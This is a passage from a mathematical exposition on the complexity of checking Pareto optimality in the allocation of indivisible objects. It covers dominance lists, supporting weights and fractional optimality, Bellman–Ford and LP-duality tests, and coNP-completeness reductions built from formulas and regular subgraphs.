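Every entry of every vector is a whole number from 0 to *W*, the largest sum of utilities that any allocation achieves. That leaves *W* + 1 possibilities for each of the *n* agents, so the list never has more than $(W+1)^n$ vectors. For each of the *m* objects, the method extends each vector in *n* ways, so the running time is of order $W^n\cdot n\cdot m$. In the example, *W* = 19 and there are two agents, so the bound is 400 vectors, but the list reaches only 14.

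For instances that come from PARTITION, the list is much shorter than the bound, because agent 1's share of the weighted objects determines agent 2's. Thirty weights of at most 1,000 each sum to at most 30,000, so the list has at most 30,001 vectors before *b* and at most 60,002 after it, compared with more than two billion allocations. The advantage disappears once the weights have about as many binary digits as there are objects, since every selection of objects can then have a different sum.

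We can also shorten the list by discarding any vector that another vector on it dominates. If one partial allocation dominates another, it still does after we hand out the remaining objects the same way in both, so the dominated one cannot lead to a Pareto optimal allocation. The allocation *p* is then Pareto optimal exactly when its vector remains on the final list. In the example, four of the last 14 vectors are dominated, including (3, 12).

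*Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) describes this shortened list for the knapsack problem, for which Nemhauser and Ullmann invented it in 1969. The two-agent problem fits this setting directly, with agent 1's bundle as the contents of the knapsack. For two criteria, the running time is proportional to the combined length of the lists built along the way.

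Röglin also gives a case where the list can't be shortened. If both agents value the objects at 2, 4, 8 and so on, all selections have different sums and no allocation dominates another. With 60 objects the list has more than $10^{18}$ vectors, although the largest utility has only 19 digits. The long list is a weakness of the method. The instance itself is easy, because two agents with identical utilities can't improve on any allocation.

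Such cases seem to be rare in practice. According to Röglin, the number of Pareto optimal solutions usually grows only moderately with problem size in applications. He proves a polynomial bound on their expected number under smoothed analysis, a model in which someone picks the worst possible instance and small random changes then alter its numbers. The reductions above depend on two agents who attach exactly the same value to all but one or two objects, and random changes would destroy that agreement. Utilities that people report in round numbers don't vary randomly in this way, but they are small numbers, so many selections merge. For two agents, the coNP-completeness therefore mainly concerns carefully constructed instances with long numbers.

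### Adding agents

If each of $n$ agents distributes 1,000 points over the objects, the list has at most $1001^n$ vectors. Discarding dominated vectors lowers the bound to $1001^{n-1}$, because for each combination of the first $n-1$ agents' totals, only the vector with the highest total for the last agent remains. The bound is then 1,001 vectors for two agents and about a million for three, which an ordinary computer handles easily. It grows to about $10^{12}$ for five agents and $10^{27}$ for ten.

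Bu and Tao also show that checking is in P when the number of agents is constant and every utility is a whole number below some constant *k*. With *m* objects, no agent's total can then exceed (*k* − 1)*m*, so for *n* agents the list has at most $((k-1)m+1)^n$ vectors. If two heirs rate 60 pieces of furniture from 0 to 2, the list has at most 14,641 vectors, even without throwing any out. For ten heirs the bound is about $7\times10^{20}$. No method can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP, because checking is strongly coNP-complete when the number of agents is unlimited.

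## Supporting weights: a short proof that some allocations have and others lack

The easy methods for finding a Pareto optimal allocation all maximize a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with one positive weight per agent. We call these supporting weights and write $\lambda_i$ for agent *i*'s weight. Because utilities are additive, an allocation maximizes the weighted sum exactly when each object *o* goes to an agent *i* with the largest $\lambda_i u_i(o)$.

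If the planner gives each object to whoever values it most, equal weights support the allocation. If she gives everything to agent 1 in the example with three agents and five objects, weights of 4, 1 and 1 work. The weight of 4 is just large enough for o5, which is worth 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, so its weighted value is 4 for both. If the agents take turns and each claims every remaining object she values, any weights that fall steeply enough from each agent to the next will work.

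The allocation in the PARTITION reduction has no supporting weights. Agent 1 holds *b*, which is worth *M* to her and *M* + ε to agent 2, so $\lambda_1$ would have to be larger than $\lambda_2$. Agent 2 holds objects that both agents value equally, so $\lambda_2$ would have to be at least as large as $\lambda_1$. These requirements contradict each other whether or not the numbers split equally, and so whether or not the allocation is Pareto optimal. Having supporting weights is therefore a stronger condition than Pareto optimality.

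### Allocations that split objects

A fractional allocation gives each agent *i* a share $x_{i,o}$ of each object *o*, between 0 and 1, and the shares of each object add up to 1. Her utility is the sum of $u_i(o)\,x_{i,o}$ over all objects. A share might be a part of the year in a holiday house, or a chance of winning the house in a lottery. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2020), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, call an allocation fractionally Pareto optimal if no fractional allocation dominates it. Allocations that leave every object whole are a special case of fractional ones, so a fractionally Pareto optimal allocation is also Pareto optimal. The converse is false, as two agents and three objects are enough to show:

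| | g | o1 | o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |

Agent 1 holds *g*, and agent 2 holds o1 and o2, so their utilities are 2 and 4. Agent 2 would like to trade for *g*, but agent 1 values o1 less than *g*, and agent 2 values o2 more than *g*. None of the other seven allocations leaves both agents at least as well off, so this one is Pareto optimal. But if the agents can split o2, agent 2 can trade two thirds of it for *g*. Agent 1's utility is still 2, and agent 2's rises to 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5.

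Supporting weights would have to satisfy $2\lambda_1\ge 2.5\lambda_2$, because agent 1 holds *g*, and $3\lambda_2\ge 3\lambda_1$, because agent 2 holds o2. These conditions simplify to $\lambda_1\ge 1.25\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_2\ge\lambda_1$, which no positive weights can both satisfy. So the allocation has no supporting weights, even though it is Pareto optimal.

One can object that this standard is too strict, because if o2 is a piano, the agents can't use two thirds of it. Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting*, consider this objection for committee elections, where a fractional committee is just as hard to implement. They answer that the stronger property shows whether an outcome is optimal only because the options are coarse. They prove that a committee has this property exactly when it stays Pareto optimal no matter how many identical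 copies replace each candidate.

The argument carries over to allocations if we cut each object into equal parts. Suppose o2 is a set of chairs that can be split into two halves, each worth 1.5 to both agents. Agent 2 can then trade o1 and one half for *g*. Her value stays at 4 and agent 1's rises to 2.5, so the original allocation is no longer Pareto optimal. Whether this matters depends on the objects. Chairs may be listed as a set only because nobody wrote them down separately, but a piano can't be divided.

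### Weights and cycles of trades

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi describe fractional Pareto optimality in two further ways, one with weights and one with a directed graph. Their result also covers shared objects and burdens such as debts, but we state it only for whole objects with non-negative values.

Draw an arrow from each agent to every object she holds, and label it with her value for the object. Then draw an arrow from each object to every other agent who values it above zero, and label it with 1 divided by that agent's value. A cycle in this graph describes a ring of trades. Agent $i_1$ gives some of $o_1$ to $i_2$, who gives some of $o_2$ to $i_3$, and so on until the last agent gives some of her object to $i_1$. The product of the labels is

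$$\pi=\frac{u_{i_1}(o_1)}{u_{i_2}(o_1)}\cdot\frac{u_{i_2}(o_2)}{u_{i_3}(o_2)}\cdots\frac{u_{i_L}(o_L)}{u_{i_1}(o_L)}.$$

Each ratio compares the giver's value for an object with the receiver's.

**Theorem.** Suppose that no agent holds an object that is worthless to her but worth something to somebody else. Then the following are equivalent:

1. The allocation is fractionally Pareto optimal.
2. The graph has no cycle with a product below 1.
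3. The allocation has supporting weights.

If the condition in the first sentence fails, the allocation is not even Pareto optimal, and it has no supporting weights.

*From 1 to 2.* Suppose that some cycle has product $\pi < 1$. Agent $i_1$ gives a small share of $o_1$ to $i_2$. Agent $i_2$ passes on just enough of $o_2$ to cancel her gain, and each later agent does the same with her own object. When the trade returns to $i_1$, she receives $1/\pi > 1$ times the value she gave away. If the first share is small enough, nobody has to give more of an object than she has. The resulting fractional allocation dominates the original.

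*From 2 to 3.* Let $\lambda_j$ be the smallest product of labels along any path from agent 1 to agent *j*. A smallest product exists because no cycle has a product below 1, so going round a cycle never makes a path's product smaller. If no path leads to some agent, we can add arrows between agents with labels large enough that every cycle's product stays at least 1. Suppose agent *i* holds *o* and agent *j* also values it. Taking the best path to *i* and then going through *o* to *j* gives the product $\lambda_i u_i(o)/u_j(o)$. Since $\lambda_j$ can't exceed this, $\lambda_j u_j(o)\le\lambda_i u_i(o)$. Every object is therefore with an agent who has the highest weighted value for it.

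*From 3 to 1.* If an object is with an agent who has the highest weighted value for it, splitting the object can't raise its contribution to the weighted sum. The allocation therefore maximizes the weighted sum over all fractional allocations too. Any fractional allocation that dominated it would have a larger sum, because all weights are positive. ∎

The weights must be strictly positive. With weights 1 and 0, giving everything to agent 1 always maximizes the weighted sum, even if agent 2 wants an object that is worthless to agent 1.

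In the example with three agents and five objects, the allocation *q* = (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4) is Pareto optimal if objects cannot be split, but it has no supporting weights. Agent 1 can give part of o1 to agent 2 in return for o2, and the product of this cycle is (16/10) × (4/8) = 0.8. If agent 2 gives all of o2 for 40% of o1, her utility stays at 11, agent 1's rises from 16 to 17.6, and agent 3's stays at 6. No further improvement is possible, since the weights 1, 1.6 and 1 support the new allocation.

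The other two allocations that are Pareto optimal and individually rational relative to *p* also lack supporting weights. In both, agent 2 holds o1 and agent 1 holds o3, and a trade between them has the product (10/16) × (4/3) ≈ 0.83. So an individually rational allocation of whole objects with supporting weights may not exist.

If the agents are willing to share objects, the difficulty disappears. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show how to turn any allocation into a fractionally Pareto optimal one by trading around cycles, without making anyone worse off. The method takes on the order of $n^2m^2(n+m)$ steps, and at most *n* − 1 objects end up shared, so two heirs need to share at most one.

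### A fast test for supporting weights

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi replace each label with its logarithm, which turns the search for a cycle into a standard problem. The product of the labels on a cycle is below 1 exactly when the sum of their logarithms is negative, so we need to check whether the graph has a cycle with a negative sum.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm tests for a negative cycle. It gives every agent and every object a number, at first zero, and goes through all the arrows in rounds. Whenever the number at the start of an arrow plus the arrow's label is smaller than the number at its end, the algorithm lowers the number at the end to that sum. If there is no negative cycle, the numbers stop changing after at most *n* + *m* rounds. If they still change after that, there is a negative cycle. The graph has at most *nm* arrows, so the number of steps is at most a constant times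 *nm*(*n* + *m*), written *O*(*nm*(*n* + *m*)). For 100 agents and 1,000 objects, this is about 110 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. If the numbers stop changing, exponentiating each agent's number gives supporting weights.

Rounding can cause errors, because most logarithms are irrational and a computer stores only some of their digits. In the PARTITION reduction, the important cycle has the product *M*/(*M* + ε). If *M* has 30 digits, the product differs from 1 only around the thirtieth decimal place, while a standard floating-point number keeps about 16 digits, so a careless implementation would miss the cycle. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi avoid the problem by running the same algorithm without logarithms, multiplying where the original adds, dividing where it subtracts, and starting from 1 instead of 0. With exact fractions, this version makes no rounding errors.

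### How few allocations have weights

With two agents who value every object above zero, only the ratio of their weights matters. Agent 1 must get every object for which $u_1(o)/u_2(o)$ is above $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, and agent 2 every object for which it is below. If no two objects have the same ratio, we can list all the allocations with supporting weights by sorting the objects by ratio and moving a dividing line from one end of the order to the other. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi count *m* + 1 of them, out of $2^m$ allocations.

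Take the two agents from the knapsack example, who value four objects at 7, 5, 4, 3 and at 6, 4, 3, 2. The ratios are about 1.17 for o1, 1.25 for o2, 1.33 for o3 and 1.5 for o4. Thirteen of the 16 allocations are Pareto optimal, and these five have weights:

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | o1 o2 o3 o4 | 0, 15 |
| o4 | o1 o2 o3 | 3, 13 |
| o3 o4 | o1 o2 | 7, 10 |
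| o2 o3 o4 | o1 | 12, 6 |
| o1 o2 o3 o4 | nothing | 19, 0 |

The allocation (o2 o4 | o1 o3), with utilities 8 and 9, is Pareto optimal but not in the table. Agent 1 holds o2 while agent 2 holds o3, although o3 has the higher ratio.

Plotting the utilities, with agent 1's on one axis and agent 2's on the other, shows why the allocation at (8, 9) has no supporting weights. Maximizing a weighted sum means moving a straight line in from the upper right until it first touches an allocation's point, which must lie on the outer boundary. The segment from (7, 10) to (12, 6) passes through (8, 9.2), so (8, 9) lies just below the segment and no such line reaches it first. A fractional allocation can reach (8, 9.2), for instance by giving agent 1 a fifth of o2 in addition to o3 and o4.

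Very many Pareto optimal allocations can lack supporting weights. In Röglin's example, where both agents value the objects at 2, 4, 8 and so on, no allocation dominates another. This remains true if we change the values slightly so that the ratio of the two agents' values is different for every object. After that change, only *m* + 1 of the $2^m$ allocations have supporting weights. With 60 objects, that is 61 out of more than $10^{18}$.

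In *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) prove that if each agent receives at most one object, every Pareto optimal matching of agents to objects is also fractionally Pareto optimal. Every such matching therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' utilities among all matchings.

The exact correspondence between weights and fractional Pareto optimality also relies on the outer boundary having only flat sides and corners, which follows from additivity. If the reachable utilities filled a disc, its highest point would be Pareto optimal, but the only line touching the disc there would give agent 1 zero weight. For such curved sets, *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) describes the Pareto optima exactly, though this may require maximizing several weighted sums in sequence.

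### Checking as an integer programme

We can also arrive at the weights by writing the checking problem as an optimization problem. Let *p* be the allocation to check and $U_i$ agent *i*'s utility under it. The variable $x_{i,o}$ is 1 if agent *i* gets object *o* and 0 otherwise. We maximize total utility while keeping every agent at or above her present level:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i\sum_o u_i(o)\,x_{i,o}\\
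\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_o u_i(o)\,x_{i,o}\ge U_i &&\text{for every agent } i,\\
& \sum_i x_{i,o}=1 &&\text{for every object } o,\\
& x_{i,o}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The allocation *p* satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least the current total $\sum_i U_i$. If the maximum is larger, some agent gains and nobody loses, so *p* is not Pareto optimal. If the maximum equals the current total, no allocation dominates *p*. Solving this integer programme therefore determines whether *p* is Pareto optimal, and is just as hard as the checking problem.

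The linear relaxation replaces the last line with $x_{i,o}\ge0$, so that agents can split objects. We can solve the resulting linear programme in polynomial time. Its maximum equals the present total exactly when *p* is fractionally Pareto optimal. *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation* (Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) uses a programme of this form to improve a given fractional allocation.

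In the example with *g*, o1 and o2, the integer programme has a maximum of 6, the same as the current total, but the relaxation reaches 6.5 by giving agent 2 all of *g*.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that looks for the best upper bound on the first one's maximum. Here we get a bound by choosing a number $\alpha_i\ge0$ for each agent and setting $\lambda_i=1+\alpha_i$. Let $\pi_o$ be the largest value of $\lambda_i u_i(o)$ over all agents. Any fractional allocation that leaves nobody below $U_i$ gives the agents some utilities $v_i\ge U_i$, and

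$$\sum_i v_i\;\le\;\sum_i v_i+\sum_i\alpha_i(v_i-U_i)\;=\;\sum_i\lambda_i v_i-\sum_i\alpha_iU_i\;\le\;\sum_o\pi_o-\sum_i\alpha_iU_i.$$

The first step adds something non-negative, and the last uses the fact that no object can contribute more than $\pi_o$ to the weighted sum.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of the $\alpha_i$ makes the bound equal to the maximum. If *p* is fractionally Pareto optimal, the maximum is $\sum_i U_i$, and so $\sum_o\pi_o=\sum_i\lambda_iU_i$. The right-hand side is the sum of each object's weighted value to the agent who holds it under *p*. No object's weighted value can exceed its $\pi_o$, so the two must be equal for every object. Each object therefore belongs to an agent with the highest weighted value for it. Since each $\lambda_i$ is at least 1, the $\lambda_i$ are positive and are supporting weights.

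The relaxation gives a quick partial check. If its maximum equals the present total, *p* is Pareto optimal. If the maximum is larger and the solution leaves every object whole, *p* is not. Otherwise the check is inconclusive. In the PARTITION instances, the relaxed maximum always exceeds the present total by ε, whether or not an equal split exists, so the maximum alone cannot show whether *p* is Pareto optimal.

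### Weights as prices

Economists can use supporting weights to define prices. If each object has the price $\pi_o$, its highest weighted value, and each agent has a budget equal to the total price of her bundle, then agent *i* gets $1/\lambda_i$ units of utility per unit of money from the objects she holds and no more from any other. She therefore can't buy a better bundle with her budget, even if she can buy parts of objects.

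In the four-object example, the weights 1 and 1.3 support (o3 o4 | o1 o2) and give prices of 7.8, 5.2, 4 and 3 for o1 to o4. Agent 1 has a budget of 7. It gets one unit of utility per unit of money from o3 and o4, but only about 0.96 from o2 and 0.90 from o1, so it cannot do better than buying o3 and o4. Agent 2 has a budget of 13 and cannot do better than buying o1 and o2.

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi trace the link between Pareto optimality and weights to the economists Negishi and Varian. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019) proves the corresponding results for divisible tasks that nobody wants. Any market outcome is Pareto optimal, and any Pareto optimal allocation in which every agent has some work is a market outcome for suitable budgets.

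If agents have to buy objects whole, prices can sometimes prove an allocation Pareto optimal even when it has no supporting weights. In the example without weights, let *g* cost 2, o1 cost 1 and o2 cost 3, so that agent 1's bundle costs 2 and agent 2's costs 4. Any whole bundle that an agent likes at least as much as her own costs at least as much, and any that she likes better costs more. An allocation of whole objects that dominated this one would therefore cost more than 6, but all the objects together cost only 6. To confirm such a proof, however, we have to check both conditions for every agent, which is again a knapsack problem.

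### Proofs of "yes"

If an allocation has supporting weights, we can verify that it is Pareto optimal by multiplying each of the *nm* utilities by its agent's weight and comparing the results object by object. This proof is shorter than a list of all $n^m$ allocations. Some fair allocation algorithms, including the one in *Fair Orientations* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), ensure Pareto optimality by aiming for allocations that have supporting weights.

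An allocation without supporting weights may still be Pareto optimal, and may have a short proof of another kind. For *q*, it was enough to notice that agent 1 had to keep o1. But checking Pareto optimality is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, Pareto optimal allocations can't all have short proofs, even with better weights or a cleverer use of prices. Becker and colleagues point out the same limit for committees.

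## Why small numbers and small bundles do not help when there are many agents

When there are many agents, the list of utility totals they can reach grows too long. Checking stays coNP-complete both when the utilities are small and when everyone owns only a few objects, so no method runs in polynomial time in either case unless P = NP. The proofs use trades among many agents that improve the allocation only if a logical formula has a solution or a graph contains a certain pattern, so they don't rely on adding up long numbers.

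### Solving a formula by trading

Bart de Keijzer gave a proof of this kind in *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems*, and published the result in 2009 with Sylvain Bouveret, Tomas Klos and Yingqian Zhang. Earlier work had covered only utilities in which a pair of objects can have a value of its own, in addition to the values of the two objects.

De Keijzer starts from a formula made up of clauses, each containing at most three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal. Deciding whether such a formula has no satisfying assignment is coNP-complete.

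For a formula with *v* variables and *r* clauses, de Keijzer creates one object for each variable, one for each clause, one for each place where a literal occurs in a clause, and one last object *s*. There are 2*v* + *r* + 2 agents:

| Agent | Holds at the start | Would also value |
|---|---|---|
| "Unassigned" agent | all *v* variable objects, worth 1 each | *s*, at *v* + 1 |
| "Satisfied" agent | *s*, worth *r* | every clause object, at 1 |
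| One agent per clause | her clause object, worth 1 | every literal object from her clause, at 1 |
| One agent per literal | her literal objects, worth 1 each | the object of her variable, at the number of times her literal occurs |

All other utilities are zero. The variable *x* has two literal agents, one for *x* and one for not-*x*, and both want the object of *x*.

**Claim.** The starting allocation is not Pareto optimal if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

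*From an improvement to an assignment.* Let *q* be an allocation that dominates the starting one. Suppose first that the unassigned agent does not get *s*. She can then reach her starting total only by keeping every variable object. The literal agents get no variable objects, so they must keep all their literal objects. The clause agents therefore have to keep their clause objects, and the satisfied agent has to keep *s*. Nobody gains, so *q* does not dominate the starting allocation after all. The unassigned agent must therefore have *s*, and the rest follows step by step:

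1. The satisfied agent has lost *s*, which was worth *r* to her, so she needs all *r* clause objects.
2. Every clause agent has lost her clause object, so she needs at least one literal object from her clause.
3. Every literal agent who has given up a literal object needs the object of her variable.
4. The object of *x* can't go to both the agent for *x* and the agent for not-*x*. Set *x* to true if the agent for *x* has it, and to false otherwise.

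Each clause agent now holds an object whose literal is true under this assignment, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

*From an assignment to an improvement.* Give each variable object to the agent whose literal is true. She can then give up all her literal objects without losing. Every clause has a true literal, so every clause agent receives a literal object and can pass her clause object to the satisfied agent. The satisfied agent then has *r* without *s*, and *s* goes to the unassigned agent, whose total rises from *v* to *v* + 1. ∎

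No utility in this construction is larger than the number of agents, so checking is strongly coNP-complete when the number of agents is unbounded.

### A formula with two clauses

De Keijzer illustrates the construction with the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not-*x*₃) and (not-*x*₁ or not-*x*₂ or not-*x*₃). It leads to 10 agents and 12 objects. One satisfying assignment makes *x*₁ true and *x*₂ false, whatever the value of *x*₃. Here is a corresponding trade, which leaves the object of *x*₃ where it is:

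| Agent | Gives up | Receives | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal *x*₁ | her literal object | object of *x*₁ | 1, 1 |
| Literal not-*x*₂ | her literal object | object of *x*₂ | 1, 1 |
| Clause 1 | her clause object | literal object of *x*₁ | 1, 1 |
| Clause 2 | her clause object | literal object of not-*x*₂ | 1, 1 |
| Satisfied | *s* | both clause objects | 2, 2 |
| Unassigned | objects of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *s* | 3, 5 |

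Six agents have to take part for one of them to gain. If any of the other five refuses, the unassigned agent can't get *s* through this trade.

A shorter trade uses not-*x*₃, which occurs in both clauses. The agent for not-*x*₃ values the object of *x*₃ at 2, so she can give up both her literal objects in exchange for it, one to each clause agent. The unassigned agent then gives up only one variable object and ends with 2 + 4 = 6.

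The formula with only the two clauses *x*₁ and not-*x*₁ gives an allocation that has no improvement. The satisfied agent would give up *s* only for both clause objects. The clause agents would then need the literal objects of *x*₁ and of not-*x*₁, and both literal agents would want the object of *x*₁ in return. There is only one such object, so the allocation is Pareto optimal.

### Two objects each

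In de Keijzer's construction, the unassigned agent may hold a large bundle. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking Pareto optimality remains strongly coNP-complete even if every agent starts with exactly two objects. If every agent starts with one object, it can be checked in linear time.

They use a matching problem about sums. Given *k* target numbers that add up to *k*(*k* + 1), the question is whether each target can be written as a sum of two numbers so that the first numbers are 1 to *k* in some order and the second numbers are too. For the targets 3, 4 and 5 this is possible, since 3 = 1 + 2, 4 = 3 + 1 and 5 = 2 + 3. The problem is hard even though the numbers are small.

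The construction has one agent for each target and 2*k* + 1 further agents arranged in a ring. The agent for target *a* starts with two objects worth 3*k* and *a* to her. Each ring agent starts with one object worth 3 to her and one worth 1. The object worth 3 is worth almost the same to the next agent in the ring and very little to anyone else. Because every ring agent needs an object worth about 3 to reach her starting total of 4, they either all keep these objects or all pass them on.

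If they pass them on, *k* ring agents fall slightly short and another *k* come out slightly ahead. These 2*k* agents can all return to exactly 4 by exchanging their objects worth 1 for the target agents' objects. The one remaining ring agent makes a tiny gain. The target agents give up everything they had and receive 2*k* objects worth at most 1, …, *k* and 3*k* + 1, …, 4*k* to them. These maximum values add up to exactly what the target agents had before, so no target agent can get more than her starting total without another getting less. The agent for target *a* must therefore get exactly 3*k* + *a*, which means one object from each group, with numbers that add up to *a*. So an improvement exists exactly when the matching exists.

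### Three utility values that depend on the formula

Aziz and colleagues also limit the number of different utilities. They start from formulas in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs exactly twice. Suppose there are *r* clauses. All utilities are then 1/(6*r*), 1 or *r*:

| Agent | Holds at the start | Would also value |
|---|---|---|
| One agent per literal | her two literal objects, worth 1 each | the object of her variable, at *r* |
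| One agent per clause | her clause object, worth 1 | every literal object from her clause, at 1 |
| *A* | one object *a*, worth *r* | every clause object, at 1 |
| *H* | the variable objects and some spare ones, *r* objects in all, worth 1 each | *a*, at *r* |

Every other object is worth 1/(6*r*). There are 5*r* + 1 objects, so even if all of them had this value, they would be worth less than 1 together. No number of these objects can therefore make up for losing one worth 1.

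The argument is close to de Keijzer's. If *H* doesn't get *a*, she must keep all her objects, and then everyone else has to keep theirs. If she does get *a*, then *A* needs all *r* clause objects, each clause agent needs a literal object, and each literal agent who gives one up needs the object of her variable. Only one of a variable's two literal agents can get that object, so the trade again yields a satisfying assignment. In this version the literal agents are the ones who gain, by giving up two objects worth 1 each for one worth *r*.

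The three utility values depend on the length of the formula. A formula with 100 clauses gives utilities of 1/600, 1 and 100, or 1, 600 and 60,000 when scaled to whole numbers, and a longer formula spreads them further apart. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast method when all utilities come from a short fixed scale, such as 0 to 3.

### Utilities from 0 to 3

Bu and Tao closed this gap in 2026 with a reduction from a graph problem. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into a left and a right side so that every edge joins a left vertex to a right one. A 3-regular subgraph is a non-empty set of edges in which every vertex the set touches lies on exactly three of its edges. Ján Plesník proved in *A note on the complexity of finding regular subgraphs* (1984) that deciding whether a graph has an *r*-regular subgraph is NP-complete for every *r* ≥ 3, even when the graph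 is bipartite and no vertex has more than *r* + 1 edges.

Take a bipartite graph with *t* vertices on each side, adding isolated vertices if one side is smaller. Bu and Tao create an agent for each vertex and two more agents, *c* and *d*. Every object has a positive value for exactly two agents:

| Objects | Held by | Worth to the holder | Worth to one other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| one edge object per edge | the left agent at one end | 1 | 1, to the right agent at the other end |
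| *t* right objects | the right agents, one each | 3 | 3, to *c* |
| *t* left objects | *d* | 3 | 3, each to a different left agent |
| *t* − 1 ordinary objects | *c* | 3 | 3, to *d* |
| one special object *g* | *c* | 2 | 3, to *d* |

**Claim.** The starting allocation is not Pareto optimal if and only if the graph has a 3-regular subgraph.

*From a subgraph to an improvement.* A 3-regular subgraph has three times as many edges as left vertices and three times as many edges as right vertices, so it has the same number of vertices, say *k*, on each side. Each left agent in the subgraph gives up three edge objects, worth 3 in all, and gets her left object from *d*. Each right agent in the subgraph gets three edge objects and gives her right object to *c*. Then *c* gives *d* the special object and *k* − 1 ordinary ones, which makes up for what *d* gave away. Every agent breaks even except *c*,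 who receives *k* objects worth 3 each and gives up objects worth 3(*k* − 1) + 2 = 3*k* − 1, so she gains 1.

*From an improvement to a subgraph.* Let *q* be an allocation that dominates the starting one. The sum of all utilities must rise, and *g* is the only object that some agent values more than its starting holder does. So *q* gives *g* to *d*, the sum rises by exactly 1, and no object ends up with an agent who values it at zero.

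Suppose that *c* receives *x* right objects and *d* gives up *y* left objects. Together, *c* and *d* gain 3*x* − 3*y* + 1, which can't be negative, so *x* is at least *y*. All the left and right agents together gain 3*y* − 3*x*, so *y* is at least *x*. Hence *x* = *y*, and each left and right agent must end with exactly her starting total. A left agent who received her left object has given up exactly three edge objects, and every other left agent has given up none. Likewise, a right agent who gave up her right object has received exactly three edge objects, and every other right agent has received none. So the edges whose objects moved touch each vertex either three times or not at all.

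At least one edge object must have moved. Otherwise *x* would be zero, and *c* would have lost *g* for nothing. The moved edges therefore form a 3-regular subgraph. ∎

The smallest example has three vertices on each side and all nine possible edges. There are 8 agents and 18 objects:

| Agents | Start with | Total | End with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three left agents | three edge objects each | 3 each | one left object each | 3 each |
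| three right agents | one right object each | 3 each | three edge objects each | 3 each |
| *c* | two ordinary objects and *g* | 8 | three right objects | 9 |
| *d* | three left objects | 9 | two ordinary objects and *g* | 9 |

All 18 objects change hands, and *c* gains 1. The only 3-regular subgraph is the whole graph, so the resulting allocation is the only one of the $8^{18}$ (about $1.8\times10^{16}$) that dominates the starting one. Removing any one edge makes the starting allocation Pareto optimal.

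If the agents could split objects, one edge would be enough for an improvement. The left agent gives her edge object to the right agent, who gives a third of her right object to *c*. Then *c* gives half of *g* to *d*, and *d* gives the left agent a third of her own left object. Each giver loses 1, but half of *g* is worth 1.5 to *d*, so she gains 0.5. Therefore, whenever the graph has an edge, the starting allocation lacks supporting weights, whether or not the allocation is Pareto optimal. The fast test for weights does not help here, because the whole difficulty is in assembling three edge objects at every vertex so that nobody has to split anything.

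### Utilities of 0, 1 and 2

Bu and Tao then prove that checking is coNP-complete even if every utility is 0, 1 or 2. They can no longer exchange an object worth 3 for three edge objects, so they split the exchange into two stages, using 4-regular subgraphs and an additional agent for each vertex.

On the left side, the additional agent receives an object from *d* that is worth 2 to her. She can then give the left agent her own two objects, which are worth 1 each to her and 2 each to the left agent. The left agent gains 4 and can give up four edge objects. On the right side, an agent who receives four edge objects can give her additional agent two objects, which are worth 2 each to her and 1 each to the additional agent. The additional agent gives *c* a single object worth 2 in return. As before, *c* passes the special object on to *d* and gains 1. A similar count of gains and losses shows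 that every improvement comes from a 4-regular subgraph.

With utilities this small, the difficulty comes only from the number of agents, since checking is in P when that number is constant. If every utility is 0 or 1, checking is easy for any number of agents, because an allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when no agent holds an object they value at 0 that another agent values at 1. Jin and Tao show that for other pairs of values, which may differ between agents, checking can be easy or coNP-complete.

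A simple questionnaire with the answers "no use for it", "would like it" and "would like it very much" would produce utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the members of a large club already hold its equipment and rate all of it this way, finding an individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation is NP-hard, by the lemma that connects finding with checking.

### One large trade

In most of these constructions, some agent gives up one object only in return for several, or several in return for one. In the construction with two objects each, almost all agents exchange both of their objects for two others, whose combined value must be high enough. When every agent gives up one object and receives one, a trade is a ring, and we can look for it by following exchanges until we return to the start. But if *A* wants a whole set of clause objects in return for *a*, the search splits into as many branches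 as there are clauses. Each branch leads to another agent who needs something in return, and two branches may need the same object. The trade works only if all the branches can be completed together.

Such a trade can be as large as we like. Suppose we apply the construction of Bu and Tao to a connected graph in which every vertex has exactly three edges. A 3-regular subgraph that contains one vertex must contain all three of its edges, and therefore its neighbours, and therefore the whole graph. With 50 vertices on each side, there are 102 agents and 300 objects, and the only Pareto improvement moves every object. No group of 101 or fewer agents can make a trade that helps one of them without hurting another, yet the allocation is not Pareto optimal.

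That instance is easy for a checker who knows how it arose, because every vertex has three edges. Hard instances come from graphs in which some vertices have a fourth edge, so the checker must choose which edges to leave out, and each choice restricts the choices at neighbouring vertices.

Each reduction bounds either the bundle sizes or the utilities by a constant, but none bounds both. When every agent holds two objects, the utilities grow with the number of targets. When the utilities are at most 2 or 3, *c* and *d* hold as many objects as there are vertices on one side of the graph.

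### Keeping the number of objects fixed

Agents may also restrict which trades they allow. For example, colleagues rearranging a shift roster may insist that everyone keeps the same number of shifts. Aziz and colleagues call an allocation conservatively Pareto optimal if no allocation dominates it while giving every agent as many objects as before.

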